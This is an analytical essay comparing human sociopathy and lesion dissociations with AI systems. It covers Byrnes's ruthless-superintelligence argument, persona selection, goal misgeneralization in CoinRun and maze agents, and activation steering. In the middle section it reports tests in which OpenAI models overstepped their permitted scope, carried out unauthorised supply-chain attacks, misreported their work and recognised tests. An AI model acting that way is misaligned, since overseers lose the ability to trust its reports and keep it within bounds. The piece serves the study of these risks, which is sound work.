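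He illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns from Ahmed that people who stand in this queue get ice cream, but joins only if he already wants some. Most people also feel some pull towards doing what others do. A pretrained model needs neither motive. After training on enough text in which people queue politely, it will write about people queuing politely, and if it is playing one of them, it will queue politely too.

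This is a serious problem for the argument from sociopaths to language models. A sociopath can watch people being kind for 40 years without becoming kind, because to him kindness is just another fact about how people behave. If Byrnes is right, the sociopath shows what happens when a mind that learns through reward lacks a social drive. But a language model can learn kind behaviour from text without any such drive.

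Byrnes accepts this consequence. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes what he calls Approval Reward, an innate human reward that makes it feel good when other people approve of us or when we imagine they would. He says language models show some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it. Others argue that this behaviour is fake or brittle, and he takes no side.

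Brains make predictions too. They receive far more sensory information than reward, and most theories of how they learn give prediction a large role. Language models seem to be special in that their predictions are also their actions. This kind of imitation may have a partial counterpart in people, who catch yawns and drift into other people's accents without apparently wanting to. Byrnes can attribute this to unconscious motives, but then it is hard to see what observation could prove him wrong. Even so, a pretrained model learns nearly everything by a mechanism that turns what it sees straight into action, and people don't learn to speak, cook or drive that way.

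### How much comes from imitation?

Byrnes estimates that when a current language model does something skilful, the explanation is 99 per cent that a human would do the same in similar circumstances. The other 1 per cent is post-training. To show what he means, he gives some "somewhat-made-up" probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
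|---|---|
| Random weights | 10^−50 |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After automatically checked rewards | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the probability by 10^47, and all the later training multiplies it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, the share that belongs to pretraining is

log(10^47) / log(3 × 10^49) ≈ 47 / 49.5 ≈ 95%.

So even the invented numbers give pretraining a 95 per cent share, not 99. The result also depends heavily on the proof's length, because a longer proof is less likely to appear by chance. If the model had started at 10^−500, pretraining's share would be 99.5 per cent. If we subtract the probabilities instead of comparing their logarithms, pretraining adds a tenth of a percentage point and post-training adds nearly 30. Byrnes has a good reason to use logarithms, since reinforcement learning can't reward a proof that the model never produces.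 But someone who wants to rely on the model would also reasonably say that post-training made the difference.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) repeats the claim that the abilities of language models come "almost entirely from imitative learning", and cites several papers from 2025. In one, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with automatically checked rewards did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the pretrained models they came from solved at least as many problems. This suggests the extra training mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in the pretraining data.

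The form of the training signal supports the same conclusion. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give a single score to an answer thousands of tokens long. A developer can therefore use a lot of computing power on reinforcement learning and still give the model far fewer separate corrections than pretraining does.

Other results count against Byrnes's view. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for longer and found that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original had failed at every attempt. Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games to copy, so reinforcement learning can create skills. The dispute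 is over how often it does so in language models.

A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, so papers about older models may soon be out of date. Byrnes had written in 2025 that his rule of thumb might fail if training with verifiable rewards grew enough, and that people should then worry more about deception. That rule is a reasonable starting point for 2024 models but is less reliable for each later generation.

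Even if the estimate were exactly right, it would only be about competence, and goals could come from elsewhere. Suppose that after pretraining a model is equally likely to answer as an honest assistant or a dishonest one, and that post-training raises the odds of honesty from 1:1 to 99:1. That is a change of about two factors of ten, compared with the 47 that pretraining contributed to the proof, but it is the change that matters most to the person talking to the model. Post-training could therefore determine what a model's abilities are used for even if pretraining supplied nearly all of them.

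### Human traits carried by text

Anthropic's researchers give a similar account of how a model gets its character. According to *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then makes some of them more likely than others to speak as the assistant. Each training answer works like a piece of evidence about who the assistant is, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

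P(persona | answer) ∝ P(answer | persona) × P(persona).

In the earlier example of the secret system prompt, suppose the model starts by treating an honest assistant and one that lies when convenient as equally likely, and that the honest one would say "I can't disclose that" 90 per cent of the time and the liar 30 per cent. Training on that answer once would raise the probability of the honest persona from 50 to 75 per cent, and training on it a second time would raise it to 90. Training on "I don't have a system prompt" would favour the liar, and the researchers expect that it would make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

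A third possible persona is honest only when it might be caught. It gives the same answers as the honest persona whenever someone is checking, so training on those answers leaves the relative probabilities of the two as they were after pretraining. Byrnes makes this point about human feedback, but he thinks pretraining already favours the honest persona, because nice behaviour in human writing is seldom a cover for callous betrayal.

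This account restores part of the analogy between humans and AI. The text that models learn from was written by people with human drives, and some of it is by or about people who lack the usual ones, such as memoirs by con men, court reports, novels about murderers, and case studies like Blair and Cipolotti's description of J.S. A model that learns to predict such people could learn that someone can reason well and care about nobody. The human dissociation would then have reached the model through its training data, even though the model has no hypothalamus.

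Some evidence suggests that models reuse what they learned about people. Researchers found a feature in Claude Opus 4.5 that is active both when the model withholds information and when it reads stories about characters who hide their thoughts. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that is associated with being an assistant. The same direction already existed in the pretrained versions, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

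Tice and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence by changing the pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, and better when they added more descriptions of AI systems behaving well. This shows that a model can acquire character traits from the text it is trained on, though the added text described AI systems, not callous people.

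A language model learns about human traits from how text portrays them, and the portrayal can be wrong. People with more psychopathic traits are, if anything, slightly less intelligent than average, but the psychopaths of popular fiction are often geniuses. A model could therefore learn a cleaner separation between intelligence and concern for others than clinicians have recorded in people. It also need not have the learning problems that go with psychopathy or amygdala damage, unless the text portrays them and the model imitates them. So the clinical details that matter so much for judging the human cases may be a poor guide to a model's imitation of them.

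Persona selection also gives a reason to expect fewer clean dissociations. If a model infers a whole character from a few answers, changing one trait will tend to change others that go with it in human writing. A developer who trains an assistant to be colder towards users might also make it more dishonest. S.M., by contrast, lost most of her fear but kept the other basic emotions.

It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the user will give the model a probability puzzle, a kind of task it tends to choose. If it lands tails, the user will have it help to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's words, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In 50 variants of the test, the pretrained model typically gave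 the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected what the model wrote even where the assistant wasn't speaking. The result is consistent both with the assistant's traits leaking into other characters and with the network acquiring preferences that don't belong to any character.

The researchers acknowledge that the evidence from features has a weakness too. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, so current methods may find a disproportionate share of reused features. In a shorter summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they are the whole explanation or will remain a good one as post-training grows. The researchers say they didn't notice personas becoming a worse guide during 2025, when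 post-training expanded substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement. The post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is incomplete even for today's models and that relying on it for the safety of much more capable systems is risky.

The human cases are relevant to a language model only to the extent that its character comes from human writing. They can suggest which combinations of traits it might imitate, such as charm without concern for others. If longer post-training gives a model goals that don't belong to any persona, studying sociopaths will do little to help predict those goals.

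## Are agents trained by reward closer to brains?

Some AI systems learn what to do from reward alone, without copying human text. Brains also learn from reward, so the human cases might tell us more about these systems than about language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes describes the "brain-like" AI he studies as more or less an actor-critic agent with a world model.

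### How an actor-critic agent works

The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation onward. The world model predicts what would happen next if the agent took a particular action. The reward function is separate from all three and determines how much reward the agent receives.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers. It is standing in a corridor, where the critic expects 4 points. It turns left and earns nothing, but the right door comes into view, and the critic's estimate rises to 7. The training procedure then computes

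error = reward + *γ* × (new estimate) − (old estimate),

where *γ* is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. With *γ* = 0.99, the error is 0 + 6.93 − 4 = 2.93. A positive error means that the turn worked out better than the critic expected. The procedure therefore makes the actor more likely to turn left in similar corridors, and raises the critic's estimate for this one.

The world model learns from a different error, the gap between what it predicted and what the robot then saw. With this model, the robot can compare plans before moving. It can predict where a left turn and a right turn would lead, use the critic to value both places, and go to the better one. In Byrnes's theory of the brain, the innate Steering Subsystem roughly corresponds to the reward function, and one of the Thought Assessors corresponds to the critic.

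Developers can keep this learning algorithm and change only the reward function, for example by rewarding the robot for blocking doorways instead. This resembles a child being born with a different innate drive, such as the intense hunger caused by leptin deficiency. If developers change the reward function after the robot has learned about the building, the result looks even more like a clean dissociation, because the robot's predictions about corridors and doors stay just as accurate.

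The match is imperfect, though. Changing the reward function has no effect once training has ended, and if training continues, the new reward also affects what the robot learns. For example, a robot rewarded for standing in one doorway sees little of the rest of the building, so its world model won't reflect later changes in those other areas.

### Does the agent want the reward?

Reinforcement learning only strengthens whatever led to the reward. It doesn't necessarily make an agent want reward, though people often say it does. Before the parcel robot earned its points, it was recognising doors, reading labels and steering round chairs, so training makes it more likely to do those things again. The robot may have no concept of points. It might end up pursuing delivered parcels, or the end of the corridor where most of the customers live.

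*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

An agent could still come to pursue reward itself. A language model has usually read about reinforcement learning before being trained with it, so it may already produce thoughts like "the grader will accept this", and a high score would strengthen them. An agent that plans with an accurate critic may also behave much as if it wanted reward. Finding out which of these happens requires experiments, not just reading the reward function.

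This makes it harder to say what a reward function corresponds to in a person. In slides on the question, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands. Whatever plays the role of reward in us should be simple enough to match the brain's innate signals, but it should also be what we are trying to achieve. The sweetness of a cake meets the first demand but hardly the second. An agent's reward function is more like that sweetness, while the goals the agent learns in training are more like an adult's concern for a friend. Anyone looking for an artificial sociopath would have to examine those learned goals.

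### Skilled agents that pursued the wrong thing

Langosco's team trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

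The team calls this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skill in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one that earned it reward. An agent that had lost its skill would miss the coin too, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell the two failures apart. They compare two explanations of the path *τ* that an agent takes. Either it was heading for some goal, or it was a "device" that reacted to its surroundings without one. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

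P(*τ* | agent with a goal) > P(*τ* | device).

In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. However, the researchers designed both paths to fit the definitions, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex settings.

The CoinRun agents had an actor and a critic but no world model, and the actor and critic had learned different goals. Across 950 images from the game, the critic gave the highest values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. So even the critic, the part most like a source of motivation, had not learned to value what the reward function rewarded. When agents were allowed to pass through the wall at the end of the level, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor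 kept going right in all 114 cases where the agent reached it.

In another game, agents earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so agents scored more by collecting every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some got stuck trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displayed pictures of the keys they already had. Some people similarly keep saving money long after they have any use for it.

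These results resemble a human dissociation only loosely. S.M. lost most of her fear because a disease damaged her brain, but the CoinRun agent did not change between training and testing. It had always headed for the right-hand end, which the researchers discovered by moving the coin. The human taste for sugar is a closer parallel, since it was useful when food was scarce and now leads to tooth decay.

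Comparing different agents comes closer to showing a dissociation. When the team placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. They had the same learning algorithm as the others but a different goal. The researchers also recorded how often agents died or got stuck, a rough check on skill, but they did so in levels where the coin was typically at the end.

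An agent that loses its skill doesn't, by definition, count as a case of goal misgeneralization. The examples therefore show that an agent can keep its skill while pursuing an unintended goal, but not how often this happens. They support the possibility claim for small agents but provide little evidence about the independence claim.

Later work repeated the result and looked for remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information and, according to the paper, learned the right goal. More varied training doesn't always work so easily. In a maze game that Langosco's team also tested, agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area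 during training.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Researchers have to change the agent itself to match the human cases more closely. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the maze networks that Langosco's team had trained. The network controls a mouse looking for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

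When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. So the network seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

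About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works roughly like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the channels tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

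The team then changed a single number out of 32,768, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked in mazes without cheese, using the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step towards the target:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. The mouse was also much harder to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the corner.

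The researchers also measured the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it while the mouse was moving. This is a form of activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In 100 mazes, subtracting the difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

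This is much closer to a human dissociation than the CoinRun result, because the researchers changed a trained network internally and it could still find its way through a maze. But they may have changed what the network detected about the cheese rather than its attraction to cheese. A hungry man who hallucinates a café will walk down the wrong street even though his hunger is normal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the difference often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese. The case of J.S. is similarly ambiguous, since he may have lost either a drive or an ability.

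The network also only solves mazes. S.M.'s lack of fear was striking because her memory and language were normal, but a maze-solver has hardly any other abilities that could remain intact.

### Would a superintelligent agent be ruthless?

Byrnes's February 2026 argument concerns far more capable AI, which could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences without help. It has these steps:

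1. An AI that chose its actions at random would never achieve such things, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Byrnes calls the second consequentialism.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans have already done, so superintelligence requires consequentialism.
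4. A consequentialist AI will pursue its objective by any means available, unless its developers build in something like human social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
5. So a superintelligent AI will be ruthless by default.

In step 4, Byrnes worries that a powerful search turns harmless-sounding objectives into dangerous ones. If the objective is that people should be happy, forcibly drugging them might score very well. If the objective penalises lying, the AI may learn to avoid getting caught instead. He says that researchers who worked with reinforcement learning before language models became dominant know this ruthlessness from experience.

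The gap between reward and learned goal weakens this argument less than it might seem. A superintelligent agent might not pursue the objective its developers wrote down, just as the CoinRun agent didn't pursue the coin, but it could be just as ruthless in pursuing another goal that had nothing to do with people. The gap mainly makes the agent's goal harder to predict. It also means that training could, by luck, produce some concern for people.

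Human sociopaths are more relevant to the agent Byrnes imagines than to language models, because that agent can't pick up kindness by predicting text. But the example of sociopaths only makes the conclusion plausible, and most of the argument depends on how search algorithms behave.

Some commenters question step 2. One points out that people constantly change their minds after surprising observations, which seems to be neither imitation nor a dangerous kind of consequentialism. Byrnes could answer that such observations change what people believe, but his argument is about how people choose what to do.

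Another objection is that, even if superintelligence needs consequentialism, developers could start with a language model trained on human writing and then train it further by reinforcement. The model might become a consequentialist with human-like goals, much as a good doctor plans carefully and still cares about her patients.

Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a box with a virtual world. Humans in that position could invent new sciences, as they have done since the Stone Age, but he thinks language models of the present kind could not. He doubts that they could work with whole new sciences held only in their prompts, so he thinks they would have to keep changing their weights to absorb their discoveries.

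One commenter suggests that careful notes might be enough, even for people whose memories last no more than an hour. Byrnes asks us to imagine such people trying to invent linear algebra. It takes much longer than an hour to get used to matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, so he expects none of them would ever understand enough to add anything new.

If the weights have to keep changing, something must decide which new ideas are worth keeping. Byrnes argues that this has to depend on whether the ideas work, or errors will build up. The models would then be training towards an objective, and the influence of human writing would fade. Suppose pretraining used *N* examples and the models later learn from *M* more. Pretraining's share is

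*N* / (*N* + *M*),

which approaches zero as *M* grows.

A more optimistic commenter proposes mixing in character training throughout. If it made up a tenth of the later examples, its share would stay near a tenth however long the process lasted. The commenter thinks such methods are more than 50 per cent likely to produce "nice AIs", and adds that people also interpret new experiences in light of values they already have.

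Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working. The method relies on the fact that, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are. If everyone who made that promise in the training text had then lied, training a model to make it would produce a model that lies. The further a model's weights move from pretraining, the less reason there is to expect that training it to promise honesty will make it honest.

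This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't show that the optimistic proposal would fail. On Byrnes's own theory, people can learn for decades without becoming ruthless partly because their innate circuits keep sending social rewards. Continued character training would be an artificial substitute for those circuits. Nobody knows whether it would be good enough, since the system the two sides are arguing about hasn't been built.

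### Reinforcement learning in recent language models

Language models allow a limited test of this disagreement, because reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of their training. If reinforcement learning weakens what they learned from human writing, later models might become more capable but less honest. Anecdotal reports that "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than earlier ones suggest this may be happening.

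A more recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in internal tests, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission, or use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

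Better performance with less honesty and restraint looks a little like a dissociation, but we can't tell from the report what caused it. Two versions of a model can differ in their training examples, reward functions and length of training. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced its decision.

The change in behaviour may also partly follow from the greater ability. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding its permission at each step. If it gives up after 10 steps, it will do so in about 1 per cent of tasks. If it keeps going for 200 steps, the figure is

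1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 per cent.

The second model would look far less restrained, although its disposition at each step is the same. OpenAI had in fact reduced "model laziness", its term for the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Greater persistence would explain the apparent lack of restraint more easily than the inaccurate reports.

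Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The company may suspect that post-training caused the deception, or it may be keeping the base model because replacing it is expensive. If the plan works, it will show that reinforcement learning can make a model more or less honest, depending on what it rewards.

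The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

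This behavior resembles that of sociopaths who know what is right but are not moved by it. But the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, much as a person might break rules in a video game but still care about them in real life.

Later models do not follow a single trend. Ability and restraint improved together in GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October 2026, at least in OpenAI's own tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the new model solved 50.3 per cent of the tasks on a difficult coding test, compared with 21.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. It was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations.

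*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so the similar scores may hide worse behaviour outside tests.

None of these comparisons varies reinforcement learning alone. To find out how it affects honesty or restraint, OpenAI would have to train copies of one base model that differed only in their reinforcement learning, then test them on tasks of equal length.

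## What would count as a comparable dissociation in a model?

Suppose developers train two copies of a model that differ in only one respect, and the second copy treats its users worse. This would resemble a human dissociation only if the second copy had lost a drive and kept its cognition. To show that, researchers would need a test for the drive, a wide range of tests for cognition, and a way to rule out the possibility that the second copy was slightly worse at everything.

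### Telling a drive from a habit of speech

A language model may write "your safety matters to us" in every email because its training text contained many emails like that. This is a habit of speech, whereas a drive should also affect what the model does when it can act.

Imagine a model that handles orders for an online pharmacy. A customer orders two medicines that are dangerous together, and the model holds the order. It may be concerned for the customer, or it may have learned to hold any order that contains that pair. Three tests would help to tell these apart:

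- Persistence across contexts. A model with a drive to protect people should also protect them when it plans a school trip or writes software for a lift, even if nobody mentions safety.
- New means to the same end. If the button for holding orders is broken, the model should look for another way, such as writing to the pharmacist.
- Acceptance of costs. The model should still protect the customer when this means completing fewer orders than its instructions ask for. Raising the cost in steps would show roughly how strong the drive is.

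The drive measure could then be the percentage of such cases in which the model protects the person.

A model can fail these tests without lacking concern. It may not know that the medicines are dangerous together, so researchers should test that knowledge separately. It may also be concerned but plan too poorly to find another way to help once the button is broken. A model can also pass for the wrong reason, such as avoiding lawsuits over customers' deaths. Researchers should therefore include cases where nobody would find out and the pharmacy would lose nothing, although a model that suspects a test may behave well anyway.

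A model's statement that it cares is easy to get but is weak evidence that it does. The model learned to talk about itself from text by people, who mostly say that they care about others, and developers often train it further to describe itself in particular ways. An intervention could remove its concern while it still says "I care about you", and training it to deny having feelings could stop it from saying so while the concern remains.

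People's self-reports are unreliable too, as S.M.'s professed hatred of snakes showed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites research in which even the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. Researchers should still record what a model says about itself, because a mismatch between its words and its actions is informative.

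### Matching interventions to human cases

The human cases differ in when and how the drive changed, and each kind roughly corresponds to something researchers can do to a model. One example is ablation, where researchers remove or silence part of a network to see what stops working.

| Human case | Intervention on a model | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| A condition present from birth, such as leptin deficiency | Remove material from the training data and train from scratch | The model may infer what is missing from the remaining text |
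| An injury in adulthood, such as K.D.'s strokes | Ablate weights in the trained model | Researchers choose the weights, whereas strokes follow the blood vessels |
| A drug, such as levodopa | Activation steering | A drug acts on a chemical system the brain already uses |
| An instruction, such as an employer's order to be ruthless | A prompt | A prompt may change which character the model imitates |

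Removing training data is the only one of the four that could show whether a model needs a drive to *acquire* an ability. But concern for others appears throughout novels, medical advice and much of history, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove a lot of knowledge. If the resulting model negotiated badly, the cause might be a lack of concern or just too little training text about people. A fair comparison would be a second model whose training data had the same amount of text removed, but on other subjects.

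Ablation and steering both act on a finished model, so they can only show whether an ability survives without the drive. Steering has the advantage that researchers can vary its strength and switch it off. If the model stops protecting customers while it is being steered and starts again afterwards, lasting damage to its abilities can't explain the change.

A prompt is the weakest intervention. If a model reasons well while following an instruction to be callous, this shows that it can combine callous behaviour with intact cognition. But the model may be no less disposed to protect people once the instruction is removed, just as an employee who obeys an order to be ruthless may hate doing it.

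Further training has no good clinical counterpart. It is more like years of experience than an illness, and it can change a model's knowledge and motives at the same time.

### Defining selectivity

To measure cognition, researchers need a capability battery, which is a set of tests of knowledge, reasoning and planning that they run before and after the intervention to see what it cost. Let *D* be the drive measure and *C*ᵢ the score on test *i* in the battery. An intervention that weakens a drive is selective if

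*D*(before) − *D*(after) ≥ *δ*, and

|*C*ᵢ(before) − *C*ᵢ(after)| ≤ *ε* for every test *i*.

Here *δ* is the smallest change in the drive that counts, and *ε* is the tolerance for each ability. Researchers might choose 25 points for *δ* and 2 points for *ε*. They should set both before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick values that make the intervention look selective.

The condition has to hold for every test because a serious loss on one test may barely change the average. If a battery has ten tests and the model drops 20 points on the planning test but its other scores stay the same, its average falls by only 2 points.

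The tests also have to be long enough. When a model's true score is 80 per cent, the margin of error on a test with *n* questions is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*).

With 100 questions, the margin of error is nearly 8 points either way, which is too wide to check a tolerance of 2 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,500 questions. A finding of "no significant difference" on a short test is therefore very weak evidence that the ability survived.

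Neuropsychologists used to declare a dissociation when a patient was impaired on one task and within the normal range on another. But a patient can score just below the cut-off on one task and just above it on the other, so that the two scores barely differ. *Wanted*, a proposal for stricter definitions in studies of single patients, also requires the two scores to differ significantly from each other. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* describes simulations in which healthy people often met the older rule for a dissociation but seldom met a rule that also checked the size of the difference.

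In a model, too, the drive measure should fall reliably more than any ability score, relative to how much each score normally varies. Studies of patients measure that normal variation in healthy volunteers. For a model, researchers could measure it in copies with random damage.

### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented percentages. The researchers have made two different changes to copies of the pharmacy model.

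| Copy of the model (invented scores) | Protects the customer | Plans delivery routes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 80 |
| After intervention A | 30 | 79 |
| After intervention B | 88 | 40 |

If intervention A lowered concern by 60 points and planning by 1, and intervention B lowered planning by 40 points and concern by 2, the two results would form a double dissociation. A test of concern that involves working around a broken button also requires planning, so to get a result like B the researchers would have to include cases in which protecting the customer takes a single obvious step.

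A ceiling effect could produce the row for intervention A even if the intervention weren't selective. Suppose the planning test uses routes with 3 stops, and the intact model can handle routes with 12. If the intervention halves that limit, the model can still handle 6 stops, and its score hardly moves. Harder routes would reveal the loss. A battery is most informative when the intact model gets a good share of the questions wrong.

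A small general loss of ability can also look like a lost drive. Suppose that protecting a customer requires the model to get 20 small steps right in a row, such as reading each label and looking up each dose, while a question in the battery takes only one step. Damage lowers its reliability from 99 to 97 per cent per step. The battery score falls by 2 points, which is within the tolerance. The rate at which it protects customers falls from

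0.99^20 ≈ 82 per cent to 0.97^20 ≈ 54 per cent.

This 28-point drop counts as selective under the definition above, even though the model's concern has not changed. Researchers can guard against this error by including long tasks unrelated to anyone's welfare in the battery.

Even a double dissociation can come from a single kind of damage. Suppose a lightly damaged copy scores 50 for concern and 70 for planning, while a heavily damaged copy scores 40 and 20. The first copy is worse at concern than at planning, and the second is worse at planning than at concern. This looks like a double dissociation, but the lightly damaged copy is better at both tasks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that this pattern can arise when two tasks depend on one shared resource in different ways. In the table above, each copy beats the other on one task, so different amounts of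 the same damage would not explain the results so easily.

### Lessons from artificial aphasia

Researchers who study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, have already tried many of these controls on language models. They damage a model and compare its mistakes with those of patients. None of this work concerns drives, but it shows how easily researchers can misinterpret the effects of a lesion.

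One control is to ablate a random part of the network of the same size as the targeted part. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, damaged 2 per cent of the units in two models, then asked them "How are you today?" After random damage, one model replied that it was doing well. When the researchers targeted units linked to Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in short, effortful fragments, the same model answered only "Yes". This is a single question, but it suggests that the choice of units mattered.

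*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging randomly chosen units matched the errors of patients, taken as a group, as well as damaging the same number of units picked out by a localising test. Without the random comparison, readers might have concluded that the researchers had found the model's language area. A claim to have found the weights behind a model's concern for others would need the same check.

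Ablating a small part of a network can also destroy nearly everything the network can do. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for parameters that matter in English, Chinese and French alike, and set the most important 1 per cent of them to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average pretraining penalty. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. In one model, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than guessing at random from the model's whole vocabulary.

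A model in that state would fail every test, including any test of concern. Cui and colleagues found much more selective effects when they ablated parameters that mattered mainly for one language. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor measure of a lesion's damage, so researchers also need to compare lesions that lower overall performance by the same amount.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues damaged five small models, each with about a billion parameters, one weight matrix at a time. They varied the amount of damage by setting each weight in the matrix to zero with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Another AI model then scored more than 112,000 answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

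Roll and colleagues compared damage to two kinds of component: attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They compared lesions only within the same model, at the same layer and dose. Feed-forward lesions caused at least one symptom in 59.4 per cent of answers, and attention lesions in 56.8 per cent. The mix of symptoms also differed, even between lesions that caused a similar number of symptoms. The team acknowledges that these controls do not perfectly match the lesions for how much they disrupt the model.

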